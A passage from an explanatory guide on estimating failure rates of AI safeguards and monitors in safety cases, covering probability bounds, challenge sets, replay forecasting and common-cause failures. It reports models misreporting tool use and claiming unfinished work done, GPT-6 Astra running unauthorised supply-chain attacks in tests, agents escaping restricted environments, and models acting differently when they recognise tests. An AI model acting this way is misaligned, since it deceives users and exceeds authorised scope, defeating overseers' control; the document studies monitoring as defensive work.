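| All three must fail | 0% | 0.0006% | 1% |

For the redundant safeguards, the highest possible risk is more than 1,600 times the independent estimate. The two structures behave so differently because overlap between failures matters much more in one than in the other. When failures are rare, the probability of at least one is close to the sum of their rates, with only a small correction for overlap. The probability that all three fail consists entirely of overlap, which separate rates don't measure.

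As in the earlier example of two monitors guarding separate exits, positive dependence makes an estimate of failure probability that assumes independence too high when one failure is enough and too low when all the safeguards must fail.

The simple sum also works for a reviewer's doubts about separate claims, but it becomes less useful as the number of claims grows. If twenty claims each hold in 95% of cases, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the guaranteed probability that all of them hold is zero. That probability would be 36% if the failures were independent and 95% if they overlapped completely. A safety case with many moderately reliable claims therefore needs evidence about dependence, even when a single failed claim is enough to defeat it.

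Joint failure rates for pairs of claims can sharpen the sum. Write S₁ for the sum of the separate failure rates and S₂ for the sum of the joint failure rates over every pair. The first two Bonferroni inequalities are:

S₁ − S₂ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ S₁

S₁ is too high whenever failures overlap, because it counts an outcome once for every claim that fails in it. Subtracting S₂ can overcorrect. With three claims, an outcome in which all three fail is counted three times in S₁ and three times in S₂, so S₁ − S₂ doesn't count it at all. Adding back the probability of a triple failure makes the result exact for three claims. With more claims, the partial sums alternate between upper and lower bounds as we add terms.

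The bounds reverse direction for the probability that everything holds, so 1 − S₁ is a lower bound and 1 − S₁ + S₂ is an upper bound. The two are easy to confuse because the second formula looks like a refinement of the first.

### Tighter limits from pairs of safeguards

Suppose the company has tested its three monitors, A, B and C, two at a time but has no record of how often all three miss the same attempt. Each monitor misses 50 of 1,000 attempts, and each pair shares 40 misses (invented figures). B missed 40 of the 50 attempts that A missed, and so did C. Those two groups of 40 must overlap by at least 30, so all three monitors missed between 30 and 40 of the same attempts. With only each monitor's total, the range would have been 0 to 50. If the monitors' misses were independent, all three would miss about one attempt in 8,000.

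The same reasoning can expose a contradiction that no check on a single pair would find. Suppose A still shares 40 misses with each of the others, but B and C reportedly share only 20. Each figure is possible by itself, but B and C must have at least 30 of A's misses in common, so they can't share only 20 in total. *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'évènements associés à certaines probabilités* (Fréchet, 1940) addresses the general question of when events with stated probabilities can exist. Probabilities are called coherent if some set of events could have them.

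Theodore Hailperin turned both tasks, finding the limits and testing coherence, into a linear program in 1965. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. For three monitors, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the attempts into the eight possible groups: missed by none, by A only, by B only, by C only, by each of the three pairs and no other monitor, and by all three.
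2. Treat the share of attempts in each group as an unknown that can't be negative, and require the eight shares to add up to 1.
3. Write each reported rate as a sum of groups. A's miss rate, for example, is the sum of the four groups that A missed.
4. Find the smallest and largest possible share for the outcome of interest. If no set of shares satisfies all the equations, the reported rates contradict one another.

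The same program can include conditional rates. A claim that P(B | A) is 0.4 becomes P(A and B) = 0.4 × P(A), which is another linear equation. If the developer can give only a range for a rate, the reviewer enters inequalities instead. The program gives the tightest range that the information allows, whereas the Bonferroni inequalities can give a wider one.

*Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents Pinference, a package for the statistical language R that performs this calculation. The example with 40 shared misses per pair takes a few lines of code. In it, *a*, *b* and *c* stand for misses by the first, second and third monitors, and *I* stands for background information.

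```
inferP(
    target = P(a & b & c | I),
    P(a | I) == 0.05,
    P(b | I) == 0.05,
    P(c | I) == 0.05,
    P(a & b | I) == 0.04,
    P(a & c | I) == 0.04,
    P(b & c | I) == 0.04
)
```

The limits are 0.03 and 0.04, as in the calculation by hand. Changing the last rate to 0.02 makes the constraints contradictory. The function then returns "NA", according to its manual, *Probability Inference for Propositional Logic*. If it returns limits of 0 and 1, the stated rates don't restrict the outcome.

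Knowing how often each pair of monitors misses the same attempt can still leave a wide range for how often all three do. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) uses Hailperin's program to compute bounds when the joint rate of every pair is available. Suppose tests show that every pair of the company's three monitors is independent, so that both monitors in any pair miss 0.25% of attempts. All three might still miss the same 0.25%, which is 20 times the 0.0125% found by multiplying their three 5% miss rates. Independence between every pair therefore doesn't justify multiplying all three rates.

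The number of groups doubles with each additional event. Ten safeguards produce 1,024 groups, which a computer can easily handle, but 30 produce over a billion. Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact limits for "at least one occurs" is NP-hard, even when the only inputs are single and pairwise rates. No known method is fast for every large problem, and few people expect to find one. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) offers faster calculations that give valid but possibly looser limits. Most safety cases combine few enough safeguards for the full calculation, so obtaining the pairwise rates is the harder task.

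### A published example with conflicting figures

A table in Bensalem and colleagues (2026) is useful for practising these checks. Their position paper proposes three layers of protection for AI agents and uses a care-home robot as its example. The user layer checks whether a plan follows the caregiver's intent and the home's policies. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and the functional layer controls its physical movements. The system counts as safe only if the guarantees of all three layers hold.

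The authors assign the guarantees illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They also assume each pair of layers fails together in 2% of cases and that all three fail together in 0.4%. For the chain rule, they assume that the operational guarantee holds with probability 0.94 given the user guarantee, and the functional guarantee with probability 0.96 given both. Their table compares several ways to calculate the probability that the system is safe. The last column below gives the correct status of each.

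| Calculation | Result | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | 0.770 | Lower bound |
| 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 | 0.830 | Upper bound |
| 0.830 − 0.004 | 0.826 | Exact probability, given the joint failure rates |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 | Exact probability, given the conditional rates |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 | Exact probability only under independence |

The 0.830 that Bensalem and colleagues present as a lower bound is an upper bound, because it comes from the Bonferroni formula 1 − S₁ + S₂. Their own exact figure, 0.826, is below it. A reviewer who relied on 0.830 as a guaranteed minimum would overstate the system's safety. Adding only two of the three pairwise rates does give a valid lower bound, 0.770 + 0.04 = 0.81, because a case in which all three layers fail still counts once as a failure.

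The two results labelled exact, 0.826 and 0.857, also conflict. The conflict starts with the user and operational layers, which fail in 5% and 10% of cases and fail together in 2%. At least one therefore fails in 13% of cases, and both guarantees hold in 87%. Dividing 0.87 by 0.95 gives a probability of about 0.916, not 0.94, that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does. A value of 0.94 would require the two layers to fail together in 4.3% of cases, more than twice the stated rate.

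The Fréchet bounds alone allow a conditional probability from about 0.895 to 0.947, so the conflict with 0.94 appears only when the pairwise rate is included. For the whole system, the linear program has one unknown left, the probability *t* that all three layers fail. The system is safe with probability 0.83 − *t*. Because a triple failure is also a failure of every pair, *t* must lie between 0 and 0.02. The probability that the system is safe is therefore between 81% and 83%, which rules out 85.7%.

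An appendix to the paper suggests why the figures might be inconsistent. It describes the conditional rates as each layer's performance on plans that have passed the earlier layers, in a scenario where the user layer removes plans that would cause trouble later. But a plan can pass a check without meeting the guarantee, and the authors acknowledge that the user layer can approve a bad plan. The 0.94 might therefore be the rate among all approved plans, while the formula requires the rate among plans that meet the user guarantee. Alternatively, the conditional rates and the joint failure rates might describe different scenarios. In either case, 0.826 and 0.857 are not two calculations of the same probability, so the table can't show that one method is more precise than the other.

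Each set of figures is consistent on its own. A developer could keep the conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96 and drop the 2% joint failure rate, or keep the joint failure rates and change the conditional rates to about 0.916 and 0.949. The paper describes all the quantities as illustrative, so the conflict is not evidence about the safety of an actual robot. The chain rule still holds, since both methods give 0.826 with the revised conditional rates.

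The paper also warns that a higher rate of joint failure increases the true risk even as the supposed lower bound on safety rises. But with the three separate rates fixed and one failure enough to make the system unsafe, more overlap reduces the risk. Raising the pairwise rate from 2% to 3% lowers the possible risk from 17–19% to 15–17%. The supposed lower bound rises to 0.86, which is above the highest possible probability of safety, 0.85. The warning would be right for redundant safeguards, or if a shared weakness added new failures to every layer.

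## Telling challenge-set results from the frequency of failure in use

The rates in a safety case can be consistent with one another and still be measured on the wrong cases. Developers usually measure miss rates on a challenge set, a collection of test cases chosen because they are difficult, adversarial or known to have caused failures. Hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses, since a random sample of ordinary sessions might not contain a single attempt. But the overall miss rate depends on how many hard cases someone chose to put in the set.

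### Two miss rates and a prevalence

Suppose the company stages 1,000 thefts, most of them well disguised, and its monitors miss 241, a miss rate of 24.1% on the challenge set. In use, the monitors miss only 2.5% of attempts, because most real attempts are cruder. The company also needs to know how often attempts occur in use, called the field prevalence, which here is one session in 10,000. These figures are invented.

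Multiplying the miss rate in use by the field prevalence gives 2.5 undetected thefts per million sessions. Using the challenge-set miss rate instead would overestimate this at 24.1. The challenge-set rate can also lead to an underestimate if real attempts include methods that are missing from the challenge set.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both challenge-set results and figures for the frequency of failure in use for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The "challenging prompts" in the table come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

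| Type of content | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Violence has the highest failure rate on the challenging prompts, but unsafe sexual content was eight times as common as violence in use. The two types with a rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts both occurred in use. The columns can differ in this way because the first measures failures per challenging prompt and the second measures failures per reply, including replies to harmless requests.

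### Reweighting by type of case

A developer can sometimes convert a challenge-set result into a miss rate in use by sorting the attempts into types:

miss rate in use = sum over all types of (share of attempts in use × miss rate on that type)

This is the law of total probability, with the shares taken from use and the miss rates from the test. The invented figures below produce the two miss rates in the company's example.

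| Type of theft | Staged | Missed | Miss rate | Share of attempts in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Disguised as routine work | 400 | 40 | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Split into small steps | 500 | 200 | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| All types | 1,000 | 241 | 24.1% | 100% | 2.5% |

The formula is valid only if the miss rate within each type is the same in use as in the test. The rates won't match if the testers picked the hardest examples of each type, if the test environment differs from the real one, or if the AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. A reviewer should therefore ask how the testers chose cases within each type, as well as how many they chose.

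The types must also cover everything that happens in use. If 3% of real attempts belong to types that nobody tested, the reviewer can allow for any miss rate on them from 0% to 100%, which would put the company's overall rate between 2.4% and 5.4%. Untested types are a practical concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not caught.

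The shares can be wrong too, because a company usually learns about attempts from its monitors. Of every 1,000 real attempts in the example, 20 are split into small steps, but the monitors flag only 12 of them, so the hardest type looks rarer in the logs than it is. Dividing 12 by the 60% catch rate for that type gives the true count of 20.

Challenge sets built from past failures can also make a replacement monitor look better than it is. In the earlier test, monitor B missed 40% of the attempts that monitor A missed. Suppose the company collects A's misses as its challenge set and then replaces A with B. The miss rate on the set falls from 100% to 40%, even though B misses as many attempts overall as A did. The set leaves out the attempts that A caught, which include the rest of B's misses. A fair comparison needs cases chosen without regard to how either monitor performed.

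### Attackers who choose their methods

Reweighting assumes that the mix of attempts stays the same, but people who want to cause harm respond to the safeguards. If thieves learn that splitting a theft into small steps works 40% of the time, they have a strong reason to switch to it. If they all do, the company's miss rate rises from 2.5% to 40% with no change in the monitors. In the earlier example of clumsy and skilled users, the mix changed because some people gave up. Here the same people change their methods, so the mix depends on the miss rates.

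A reviewer can deal with this by using the highest miss rate for any type, which is an upper bound on the overall miss rate for any mix of the tested types. The bound doesn't cover methods attackers haven't invented yet. A red team that can change its approach, as in the misuse safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, comes closer to measuring those than a fixed list of prompts does.

Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news article from April 2025, describes a test of a monitor that OpenAI had built for prompts about biological and chemical threats. In a simulation of the blocking system, OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini refused 98.7% of a fixed list of risky prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not account for people who try new prompts after a block, and said it would continue to rely partly on human monitoring. The remaining 1.3% is therefore the miss rate per prompt on OpenAI's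 list, not the share of determined users who would eventually get an answer.

### Forecasting failures by replaying conversations

For failures that arise in ordinary use, a developer can avoid reweighting by drawing the test cases from use in the first place. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, do this by replaying old conversations with a new model:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
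2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers fix a grading prompt for each category they want to track.
4. The share of replies in each category becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results.

Situations appear in the sample in proportion to how often they arise in use, so nobody has to define types of situation or estimate their shares. The result is the field prevalence of misbehaviour, which combines how often each situation arises with how often the model fails in it. This prevalence is not a miss rate for any safeguard.

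The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to false claims about tool use. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results apply to chat and not to agents like the one in the company's database.

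Williams and colleagues first asked whether replay could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among categories that also had challenging prompts and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model's failure rate on these prompts was 0.0%, so they predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Replay still did better, but the comparisons are few and cover the same few categories repeatedly.

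The researchers had also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before they saw its results in use. The first was that replay would forecast rates better than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The data did not support this. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was a good guess. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

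The second hypothesis was that replay would beat forecasts based on challenging prompts. Replay did so in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the replay method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. With the original forecasts, made before release, the p-value was 0.13. The evidence that replay forecasts exact rates better than challenging prompts do is therefore suggestive at best.

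OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might lead to a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled. If a safety case had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 (an invented figure), the forecast would have supported releasing a model whose observed rate was more than three times the limit.

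To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same as in use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the reweighting formula, the mix of cases carried over fairly well from one model to the next, but the failure rates within those cases did not, because the test setup differed from the real one. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, and say they have since fixed it.

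Replay does seem to solve the problem of models that recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, conventional evaluations will make its failures look rarer than they are.

OpenAI says that replay, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one example. The company's limit of one serious theft in a million sessions is far too low for replay on this scale to check, and OpenAI says developers still need red-teaming and targeted tests for such risks.

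### Forecasts from public conversations

Reviewers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public dataset could be used instead. They used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They compared the resulting forecasts of failure rates in 19 categories with the rates in actual use. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the related test by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

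WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. The six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. The exact multiple is hard to interpret because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures can't be averages of the same kind. Errors in the agentic categories were also significantly larger on a separate statistical measure, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

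The short conversations in the dataset may explain this result. About two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so a model had few chances to misreport a long task. The real rates in the comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so the study doesn't show how WildChat would perform for a coding agent.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and networks that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. When this simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model mistook its output for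 real tool output 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Realistic transcripts make accurate forecasts more plausible, but a reviewer would still want to see how forecasts for agents compared with what the agents later did.

### The setting behind a test result

Some tests deliberately put a model in a situation where it might misbehave. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

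The 29.2% figure applies only to this test setting. Astra was working on AISI's security task in a simulated environment, without the classifiers OpenAI normally uses to block such activity. When Astra asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. After AISI clarified in the instructions what was in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally.

In the chain of conditional rates, the 29.2% result is therefore an attempt rate, and it applies only to use that resembles the test. It isn't the share of all sessions in which Astra attacks outside systems. It also isn't a miss rate for OpenAI's safeguards, because the classifiers were off during the test. A developer would still need to know how common such use is and how often the classifiers miss this kind of attack.

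It is unclear whether the rate in a comparable real setting would be higher or lower. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that its environment was not real. The difficulty of the task may matter too. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as seeing good reason, in earlier tests, to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. AISI added that this did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

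Tests in different settings can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that Astra exceeded its scope more often than Sol did. Both findings could be correct if Astra oversteps less in most work but more in difficult security tasks. A reviewer should ask which setting is closer to the proposed deployment before choosing a rate, and a case that covers both kinds of work needs both rates.

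### A known incident as a test

In October 2026, OpenAI tested its strengthened monitoring on the recorded behaviour of the agents in the July incident involving Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face's systems.

The new monitors' success on the reconstructed incident is good evidence that they can recognise it, but one known case isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so success here is less surprising than success on an unfamiliar case would be. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, points out that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

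Diario TI also reports that the incident began during internal evaluations in which OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The replay measures how well the monitors perform when they are running, so a safety case also needs evidence that they run wherever the agents work. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* says the monitors now cover every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run for models at least as capable as Astra.

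An alert also has to lead to a response. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, which is plausible given the 30 hours, but a recording can't show what the staff would have done or how the agents would have reacted. The live breach in September is better evidence of this, because a person began reviewing it three minutes after the monitors flagged it. But it is weak evidence about the miss rate, because a list of incidents the monitors caught leaves out any they missed.

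### Reviewing activity that raised no alarm

To find misses in use, someone has to examine activity that the monitors did not flag. Reviewing all of it is usually impractical, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often misses occur. OpenAI's 5% sample of the activity that its first screen clears serves this purpose. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the screen can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

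Suppose the company's monitors flag 90 sessions that turn out to be real theft attempts. The company then reviews a random 5% of the unflagged sessions and finds one more attempt. Each unflagged attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the estimates from these invented figures are:

estimated misses = 1 / 0.05 = 20

estimated miss rate = 20 / (90 + 20) ≈ 18%

The company should also raise its estimate of how many attempts occur from 90, based on its alarms, to about 110, based on the sample. Counting only flagged attempts understates the attempt rate by the share that the monitors miss.

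An estimate based on one discovery is very uncertain. When a sample contains one case, a standard 95% interval for the average number of cases in such samples runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 0.05 gives between 0.5 and 111 missed attempts, so the miss rate could be from under 1% to about 55%. The lower end refers to the long-run rate, but the rate in this batch is at least 1 in 91 because the company has found one miss.

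Reviewing more sessions narrows the interval. If the company reviewed 20% of the unflagged sessions and found four attempts, it would again estimate 20 misses, but the interval for the miss rate would run from about 6% to 36%. It could also review a larger share of the suspicious-looking sessions than of the others, as long as it divides the number of attempts found in each group by the share it reviewed there. If it reviewed half the suspicious sessions and found six attempts, it would estimate 12 in that group. If it reviewed 1% of the remaining sessions and found one attempt, it would estimate 100 there, so rare discoveries among apparently harmless sessions can make up most of the total estimate.

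The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every attempt in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 60%, the one discovery represents about 33 misses instead of 20, and the estimated miss rate rises to 27%. The company can measure the reviewer's own miss rate by hiding staged thefts among the sessions, but that rate will apply to real attempts only if the staged thefts resemble those that the monitors miss. If the reviewer overlooks the same attempts as the monitors, the sample will make both look better than they are.

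An AI model reviews OpenAI's 5% sample, so the sample can reveal what the first screen misses and the AI reviewer catches, but not what both miss. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the screen, so the sample provides no estimate of misses there. A safety case for those settings would need a separate random sample of the activity that the AI reviewer cleared, preferably checked by people. NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI's monitoring of external customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Without another way to confirm those cases, the number of true ones would also be uncertain.

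### What zero failures can show

Sometimes a test or a review finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If the monitors miss none of 300 staged thefts, the miss rate on thefts of that kind could still be as high as 1%. Sheahan and Carroll give the same result in another form, that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of an event with a true rate of 0.003%. To support its claim of at most one consequential failure per million sessions in this way, the company would need about three million sessions with no such failure, or about 4.7 million with one.

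The rule also applies to reviews of unflagged activity. If the company had found no attempts in its 5% sample, the upper limit would be three attempts in the sample, or 60 across all unflagged activity. With 90 flagged attempts, the miss rate could still be as high as 40% (60 of 150).

The cases must be independent and representative of use. A million sessions from 100 customers may be poor evidence about another customer if failures depend on how each customer has set up the agent. Failures must also be visible when they happen. Williams and colleagues allowed for imperfect detection in their third hypothesis, which was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a threshold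 of roughly 2.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 under the rule of three. The audit found no new kinds, but the threshold depends on the assumption that ten appearances are enough for detection.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents over five months, and that none triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and the records are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5 such alerts per 10 million records. This bound applies to alerts, and scheming could be more common. If the monitor recognised only one in ten cases of scheming (an invented figure), the bound on scheming would be ten times as high, and if the agents could hide scheming completely, the count of zero would set no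 bound on it.

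## Estimating how often safeguards fail together

Better sampling improves the estimate of each safeguard's miss rate, but it doesn't measure how often two safeguards miss the same attempt. If monitors A and B each miss 5% of attempts, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5% (the Fréchet bounds). Engineers in other fields have tried to narrow that range with theory and rules of thumb. Their experience suggests that failures usually overlap more than multiplying the individual rates would predict, and that the only way to find out how much more is to measure it.

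### What safeguards have in common

Common-cause failures are multiple failures that share a cause. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry looks for them by listing what components share, such as design, hardware, maintenance and surroundings.

A similar list for AI safeguards would start with training. Two monitors built from the same base model, or trained on the same examples, may both miss a kind of theft that the training data left out. Monitors built from different models can still share a weakness if they read the same signal, such as an agent's written reasoning. Two teams that work from the same written definition of theft will also share any gap in it.

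A failure in shared infrastructure can disable safeguards that have nothing else in common. Suppose that monitors A and B each miss 5% of attempts independently while running, but both depend on a logging service that is down 0.5% of the time (invented figures). During an outage, both miss everything. Their joint miss rate is then about 0.75%, three times the 0.25% it would be without outages. The outages add only about half a percentage point to each monitor's own miss rate, so a reviewer who looks at the monitors separately could easily dismiss the outages as minor.

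Removing all these connections still wouldn't make the monitors independent, because some attempts are hard for any monitor to recognise.

### Attempts that are hard for every safeguard

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this idea into mathematical form for separately written versions of the same program. Their model applies equally well to monitors. Let θ(x), the difficulty of attempt *x*, be the probability that a monitor misses it, where the monitor is a random pick from all those that the development process could have produced. The result takes three steps:

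1. If two teams build their monitors independently, the monitors fail independently on any given attempt, so both miss attempt *x* with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaging over the attempts that occur in use gives the joint miss rate, which is the mean of θ².
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranging this gives:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

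The mean difficulty is the average monitor's miss rate, so the squared term is the estimate a developer gets by multiplying the monitors' miss rates. The variance is the error in that estimate, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if every attempt that occurs in use is equally hard to catch, so developing monitors separately doesn't make their failures independent.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of attempts are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Monitors A and B each miss 1% of the easy attempts and 41% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each monitor misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of attempts overall. Both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, or about 1.7% of attempts, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 0.25%. The joint rate is higher because an attempt that A misses has an 82% chance of being hard, which raises B's chance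 of missing it from 5% to 34%.

Adding more monitors of the same kind helps less than it would if their misses were independent. A third monitor would cut the joint miss rate from 1.7% to 0.7%. It would miss 41% of the attempts that got past the other two, because nearly all of those are hard.

The error can be much larger when failures are concentrated in a few rare cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a contrived example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034%. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and fails only within the remaining 1%.

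The same mathematics applies to outages. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains that hardware components fail together because each component's probability of failure varies with its operating environment. A logging outage is an environment in which both monitors are certain to fail.

The formula is better for explaining dependence than for predicting it. It gives an average over all the pairs of monitors that a process might produce, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Estimating the difficulty of a single attempt would require testing many independently built monitors on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the level of dependence rather than assume it.

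### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different one, with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

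The covariance is positive if attempts that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the monitors fail together less often than multiplication predicts. The table pairs monitor A from the example above with four possible partners, and all its figures are invented.

| Monitor B | Misses, easy attempts | Misses, hard attempts | Misses overall | Both miss |
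|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses as A | 1% | 41% | 5% | 1.69% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Strong where A is weak | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.07% |
| Worse overall, but even | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00% |

The monitor that misses 20% of attempts is a better partner for A than a second monitor like A. It misses four times as many attempts overall, but it catches more of the hard attempts, which are the ones A misses. A company that ranked candidates by overall miss rate would therefore choose the wrong one. However, using a different approach doesn't guarantee a better pair. If the second monitor missed 40% of attempts, hard and easy alike, the joint miss rate would be 2%, worse than with two monitors like A.

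A developer should not assume negative covariance without evidence. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment, but the programs came from a rather artificial setup in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They find it more plausible that different methods' difficulty functions are positively correlated but not identical. In that case, using different methods makes joint failures less common, but still more common than if the failures were independent.

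### Two rules from reactor safety

Engineers who haven't measured how often safeguards fail together sometimes estimate it from each safeguard's failure rate and one further assumption. Rausand and Lundteigen identify the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 as the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures. Its square-root method takes the geometric mean of a low estimate (the product of the two rates) and a high estimate (the smaller of the two rates). For two monitors that each miss 5%, this gives √(0.0025 × 0.05) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

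Expert reviewers later called the method arbitrary and said it had masked the uncertainty about control-rod failures. The separate rates don't make the geometric mean more likely than any other value in the range. The method also implies that better safeguards share a smaller proportion of their failures. Two monitors with 5% miss rates would share 22% of their misses, while two with 0.01% miss rates would share only 1%. But if improvements mostly remove the easy failures, better safeguards may share a larger proportion.

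The beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β, comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If two monitors each miss 5% of attempts and β is 10%, both miss 0.5% of attempts through shared causes and about 0.2% by coincidence, for a total of about 0.7%.

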